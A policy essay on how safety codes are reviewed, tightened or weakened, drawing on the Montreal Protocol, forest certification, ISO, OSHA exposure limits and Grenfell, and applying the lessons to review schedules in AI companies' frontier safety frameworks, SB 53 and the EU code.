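The Montreal Protocol, a treaty between governments rather than an industry code, has an unusually good mechanism for tightening rules. Countries signed it in 1987 to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987)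 lists further adjustments in 1995, 1997 and 1999.

The parties base these changes on regular assessments, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990). The UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that the 1992 adjustments bound every party, so a reluctant country could not keep the old timetable by declining to ratify the new one. The 1992 adjustments took effect about ten months after the meeting. The 1990 adjustments took just over eight months, judging by the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

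The ozone layer is recovering. The WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the ozone shortfall was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. NOAA (2026) reported that weather caused a greater loss in 2026, but said long-term recovery was still on track.

A phase-out timetable tightens limits only on the uses it covers. The Montreal Protocol largely exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as raw materials for other products. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

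A timetable that applies to everyone also weakens the ratchet effect, because what a firm must do does not depend mainly on its own performance. A firm that has invented a substitute may want the rule to tighten sooner, since its rivals will have to buy one. An AI company with a better misuse filter might have the same motive if rivals could license it. But AI companies would find fixed dates harder to use than chemical companies did, because nobody knows when a particular capability will appear.

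### Competition between forest certification schemes

Forest certification lets timber companies show buyers that they meet environmental and social standards. In the United States, environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the forest industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a more industry-friendly alternative. Together they cover about a third of commercially harvested timberland.

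*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares FSC's and SFI's US standards on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016, measuring how many issues each standard covered and how many of its requirements were mandatory and specific. Coverage was similar and changed little. Both standards became more prescriptive, but FSC's changed more. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's might have benefited them.

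This difference may explain why people disagree about the schemes. CRS's *Forest Certification Programs*, a report for Congress, describes them as very similar in many respects, and they do cover similar topics and both use independent auditors. SFI had moved to full outside auditing and added public reports by the time Dovetail Partners (2010) reviewed it.

Competition may have helped raise both standards, but the comparison cannot prove it. Both schemes added rules on carbon emissions in 2010, for example, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was copying the other or both were responding to something else. They also compared only the written requirements, not how strictly auditors applied them.

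Gulbrandsen (2005) found in *Sustainable Forestry in Sweden* that competition had made FSC and a scheme dominated by forest owners more alike. But the latter had not changed its decision-making rules to reduce the owners' influence, so they could weaken its standard later if FSC became less of a threat.

Competition can also lower the average firm's standard even while every scheme gets stricter. Suppose 100 forestry firms follow a scheme with a strictness of 10. A cheaper scheme with a strictness of 6 appears, and half the firms switch to it. Over the next few years the schemes rise to 11 and 7, yet the average across firms is now 9, down from 10. The cheaper scheme still helps if it attracts firms that would otherwise have followed no code.

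The clearest cases of competition lowering standards involve the people who check compliance rather than those who write the codes. Gujarat's plants could choose lenient auditors, and American accounting firms often changed their peer reviewer after a bad opinion. Competition is more likely to raise standards when the people choosing between schemes want safety and can recognise it. Some timber buyers do, but most people who use AI models cannot tell which company has better protection against misuse.

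### How standards fall one company at a time

A downward ratchet forms when each company is allowed to relax its safeguards because a rival did, but is not required to restore them afterwards. Competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks can create this ratchet even if each company promises to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to.

Suppose three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each promise 20 days of outside testing before they release a model.

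| Month | What happens | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | All three make the promise | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| February | Cedar runs short of money and cuts its testing | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| April | Birch cuts its testing, citing Cedar | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| June | Alder cuts its testing, citing Cedar | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| September | Cedar's finances recover and it restores its testing | 14 | 12 | 20 |
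| November | Cedar cuts its testing again, citing Birch | 14 | 12 | 13 |

By November the money problem is over, but average testing has fallen from 20 days to 13. Every company that cited a rival kept its own tests longer than that rival's, so each had followed its competitor clause.

An expiry date would reverse these cuts if the companies drafted it carefully. If each cut lapsed after six months unless the rival that prompted it was still testing for less than 20 days, Birch would return to 20 days in October and Alder in December. The clause would also have to stop companies from citing a cut that was itself a response to a rival. Otherwise Birch and Alder could keep renewing their cuts by citing each other, and Cedar could cite Birch in November.

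Requiring companies to publish a justification before each cut, and to update it while the cut lasted, would put pressure on them. In September, Birch would have to explain why it still needed shorter tests when Cedar had gone back to 20 days. California requires only one explanation, which can come up to 30 days after a material change. Even the stricter rule would work only if Birch's customers, staff or investors cared about a bad explanation.

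If cuts needed outside approval, an official could stop the sequence in February by refusing Cedar's cut or allowing it for only one model. Birch and Alder would then have little to respond to. Delay would also do less harm than it did with Australia's telecoms code, because the stricter 20-day promise would stay in force until the official decided.

Companies can avoid this sequence by starting with modest safeguards and promising to strengthen them if their rivals do. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic moved toward this approach in 2026. But if Alder, Birch and Cedar all start at 10 days and each waits for the other two to reach 20, none will move. Promising to match even one rival's better safeguard would help once a company went first, and a regulator could require all three to move on the same day.

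## Review dates, review triggers and delay

A promise to match a rival's better safeguard helps only if somebody notices the safeguard and acts in time. Safety codes differ in who can start a revision and what happens if nobody does.

### Four ways to reopen a code

| Arrangement | Who can start a revision | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | Nobody needs to, because the date starts the review | The old text stays in force until somebody changes it |
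| Expiry unless renewed | Anyone with the power to renew the rule | The rule lapses |
| Review trigger | Anyone with the power to declare that the event has happened | The old text stays in force |
| Author's discretion | The author | The old text stays in force |

Only expiry changes the rules without a further decision. Most of Australia's federal regulations, for example, lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. This can backfire in a safety code, because a firm that dislikes a duty only has to wait for it to end.

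Letting a permission expire is safer. Suppose the invented battery warehouses could store 500 packs in a room for only two years at a time, after which the limit would fall to 100 unless the owners presented new fire tests. At five kilowatt-hours each, 100 packs would hold 500 kilowatt-hours, as much as the original limit allowed.

A trigger could work faster. For example, it could require the association to set a new limit within 60 days whenever the energy in a typical pack rose by 20%. But somebody would have to measure the packs, and the owners would have little reason to look for a change that would reduce their storage space.

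### The five-year review of ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, reviews each standard at least every five years, according to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, an account that ISO supplied. The committee in charge can start a review earlier. If it does nothing, ISO automatically sends its members a ballot on whether their country uses the standard and whether the standard is technically sound. ISO proposes withdrawing a standard that fewer than five countries use.

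An automatic ballot doesn't guarantee a careful review. So few members responded to ISO's ballots that in 2016 it made voting compulsory for members participating in the relevant committee. A national body can still vote without consulting the people who use the standard, and the committee decides what to do with the results.

ISO checks response rates every year, but its account gives no figure for how often a review leads to a revision. SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reports that ISO kept the 2015 edition of its quality management standard unchanged after a five-year review. In 2026 BSI, the British standards body, was advising users how to prepare for a new edition. About a decade between editions may do little harm in quality management, but five years between reviews would be far too long for a hazard that changes every few months.

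### Exposure limits that stopped in 1968

US law sets no regular review date for workplace chemical limits. OSHA took most of its limits from ACGIH's 1968 list, under what Roach and Rappaport call a one-time provision for adopting existing standards. ACGIH kept lowering its own values, but OSHA had to go through a full rulemaking to adopt the lower values.

In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule that lowered 212 exposure limits and added 164 new ones. Industry groups sued because they thought some of the limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought some were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit.

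OSHA had cut the workplace exposure limit for n-hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves, from 500 parts per million to 50, but the ruling put it back to 500.

OSHA said in 2014 that about 95% of its workplace chemical exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. It has since tightened a few, including those for silica and beryllium, but more than 400 are probably still the same. OSHA describes many of its limits as outdated and inadequate. Some workers have better protection because states such as California set stricter limits and some employers voluntarily follow newer ones.

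The court's concern was reasonable, since a rule covering hundreds of chemicals could impose large costs without good evidence for each one. But the 1968 limits had never passed the same test. Congress had made the old list easy to adopt and hard to tighten, so the burden of proof favored whichever limit was already in force. A review date alone would not have fixed this, because OSHA already knew its limits were old. It had difficulty completing a revision that would survive in court.

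### Fire guidance between Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In England, a fatal fire and a coroner's recommendation prompted a review of official guidance, but the government had not finished the review when a much worse fire happened.

In July 2009 a fire killed six people at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London. In March 2013 the coroner recommended that the government department responsible for building rules review Approved Document B, the government's guidance on meeting fire safety regulations, and clarify its advice on fire spreading over outside walls. The department planned a new edition for 2016–17 but had not published it by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

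The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the department had not treated the coroner's recommendation with any urgency and that officials had not clearly explained to the minister what it required. According to the inquiry, the department was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding by 2016 but did not act. A drive to cut regulation so dominated its thinking that the department delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

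The government's guidance accepted outside panels on tall buildings if they met a standard called Class 0, which depended on how a panel's surface reacted to fire, so a panel with a highly combustible plastic core could meet it. The inquiry found that such panels had burned violently in a test for the government in 2001, but the government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

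Industry notes interpreting that guidance did not have its official status. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, a group of building inspection bodies, described several ways walls with combustible materials could comply. One was to use a desk study of earlier fire tests instead of a new test. NHBC, which inspects and insures new homes, published a note in 2016 on common types of wall that it would accept. The inquiry criticised NHBC more broadly for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation in tall buildings contrary to the government's guidance.

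These notes don't excuse the government's delay. However, unclear official guidance gave industry years to spread its own interpretation, and inspection bodies that helped write the notes also decided whether buildings complied.

A faster revision might not have saved Grenfell Tower. Contractors were refurbishing the building by 2014 and finished in 2016, so clearer guidance would have had to appear soon after the coroner's letter to affect the work. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled buyers about their products and that firms working on the tower had failed to meet their existing responsibilities.

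Still, the government could act faster when it chose to. In December 2018, 18 months after the Grenfell fire, it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall residential buildings. The department had been required to answer the coroner within 56 days, but it had no binding deadline for revising the guidance. A review trigger needs a date for finishing the review as well as starting it, because otherwise officials can truthfully say for years that a review is under way.

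### How much AI can change between reviews

A tolerable delay depends on how fast the hazard changes. For AI, one rough guide is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, after *T* months it will have grown by a factor of

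2^(T/3.6)

The length of task that AI models can complete is growing about 1.8 times in three months, a pace that gives 3 times in six months, 10 times in a year and 100 times in two years. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. Another year at this pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks.

A yearly review schedule can become weaker without anyone changing it if the doubling time shortens. In early 2025, the trend since 2019 was a doubling about every seven months, or about 3.3 times growth between yearly reviews. Doubling is now faster, so a company would have to review its code about every six months to keep growth between reviews at 3.3 times.

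These figures depend on the trend continuing and on METR measuring it correctly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month figure were off by 10%, growth over a year would be between about 8 and 13 times, which would hardly change the case for faster reviews. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

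The length of the software tasks a model can complete is a proxy for its capability, but the danger it poses also depends on what else it can do, who can use it and what safeguards it has. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is therefore not necessarily ten times as dangerous. A model could also become much more dangerous by gaining one new skill, even if the length of the tasks it can complete barely changes.

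Task length is an uneven measure even of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than those that took two minutes, but difficulty rose more steadily beyond that. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth factors are useful for comparing review schedules, but a company cannot use them to work out how much stronger its safeguards need to be.

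### Review schedules for AI

The following table lists the main schedules and the growth in task length each would allow at the current pace. It includes two older testing schedules because they combined a date with a trigger.

| Document and what it covers | Regular interval | Growth in task length | What can prompt earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current policy: Risk Reports | 3–6 months | 1.8–3 times | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal one with significantly greater risks |
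| Anthropic's current policy: revision of the policy itself | None | No limit | A proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's current policy: outside review of whether it followed its main procedures | About a year | 10 times | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's version 2.0 (2024): full tests of a model | 6 months of improvements after initial training | 3 times | A fourfold increase in effective compute |
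| Google DeepMind's first framework (2024): tests of a model | 3 months of fine-tuning, as an aim | 1.8 times | A sixfold increase in effective compute |
| SB 53: review of a large developer's framework | 1 year | 10 times | Whatever triggers the company describes |
| SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 1.8 times on the three-month schedule | Nothing specified |
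| EU code: assessment of a framework | 1 year | 10 times | Reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it |
| EU code: report on a company's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | 3 times | Reasonable grounds to think that the company's case for accepting the risk no longer holds |

The shorter intervals mostly apply to tests and reports, not frameworks. This makes some sense, since a good framework should not need rewriting for every new model. But a company can report on a growing risk for a year before either SB 53 or the EU code requires a scheduled review of the commitments in its framework. Even then, the company may decide that the commitments need no change.

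The information in a report can also be older than its publication date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers could by then be relying on information that is seven months old, and task length would grow nearly fourfold in that time.

Anthropic's triggers reduce this gap. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a risk analysis. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to do so. However, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the risks are greater, so the company could take months to reach that conclusion without missing its deadline.

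### Choosing a trigger

A trigger tied to the pace of progress can bring tests forward when progress speeds up. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy used "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. In the current policy's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, and the six-month date would come first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and the tests would happen before the six-month date.

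Triggers based on expected capabilities can give even earlier warning. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that just one day earlier, the company had said it was uncertain but did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. A trigger that covered only models already tested might not have applied until later. But outsiders find an expectation harder to check than a test result, so a company under pressure could postpone its forecast.

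Someone other than the company should also be able to start a review. SB 53 requires a company to describe what would prompt it to update its framework, but the company chooses those events and decides whether they have happened. The company must report a serious incident to the state, but it doesn't have to revise its framework afterward. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but under Anthropic's policy, two of the company's executives propose changes to the policy itself.

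An outside body would still need to set deadlines. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would nearly double in the 100 days that Australia's online safety regulator took to get a revised search engine code. US regulators took more than ten years to approve binding cold-weather rules for power plants.

### Making codes easy to tighten and slow to weaken

Frequent revision also gives a company more chances to weaken its code, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. It published five versions of its policy in less than five months between February and July 2026, so outsiders would have struggled to debate each version before the next appeared.

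Williams and Freund, however, approve of Anthropic's continued revision of its policy. They doubt that today's frameworks will remain suitable as capabilities and risks increase, and they don't want the industry to settle on one approach too early. The history of US exposure limits supports their concern about leaving a code unchanged. A code can avoid both problems by having one procedure for changes that make it stricter and another for changes that weaken it.

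Anthropic uses the same procedure for both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public might not learn of a weaker promise until the day it replaces a stronger one. SB 53 lets a company publish a change up to 30 days later.

A better procedure would let the safety officer tighten a clause immediately and ask the board to confirm the change afterwards. To weaken a clause, the company would have to publish the new wording and its reasons 90 days in advance, get approval from an outside body, and follow the old clause in the meantime.

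There are some difficulties with this approach:

- **Some changes go both ways.** Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is one example. The slower procedure should apply to mixed changes unless the company can separate the stricter part.
- **A strict rule can be a bad one.** Anthropic's three-month testing schedule, which the company blamed for rushed tests, may have been one. A short, published exemption could deal with such a problem while the outside body considered a permanent change.
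- **Companies may promise less at the start or hide what they can achieve.** Allowing a company to label a new safeguard as a trial for six months would reduce this problem, provided it could not keep renewing the trial.

Good records would help outsiders hold companies to their safety promises. Anthropic keeps an archive of safety goals it has completed or significantly changed. For its goal on finding ways around its weapons filters, the archive shows the original wording from February 2026, the target date and the result, so readers can check whether the company lowered the goal before meeting it. Anthropic's August Risk Report also lists changes to the policy since the previous report. These records can expose a weaker promise, but usually only after the company has adopted it.

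A code should also specify what happens if a company misses the deadline for a triggered revision. The safeguards for the next capability threshold could apply automatically until the company finishes. Someone would have to define those safeguards in advance, which Anthropic found difficult, but even a simple default could work, such as limiting a new model to a small group of vetted users. The company would then lose money by delaying, and the public would not be left with an outdated rule.
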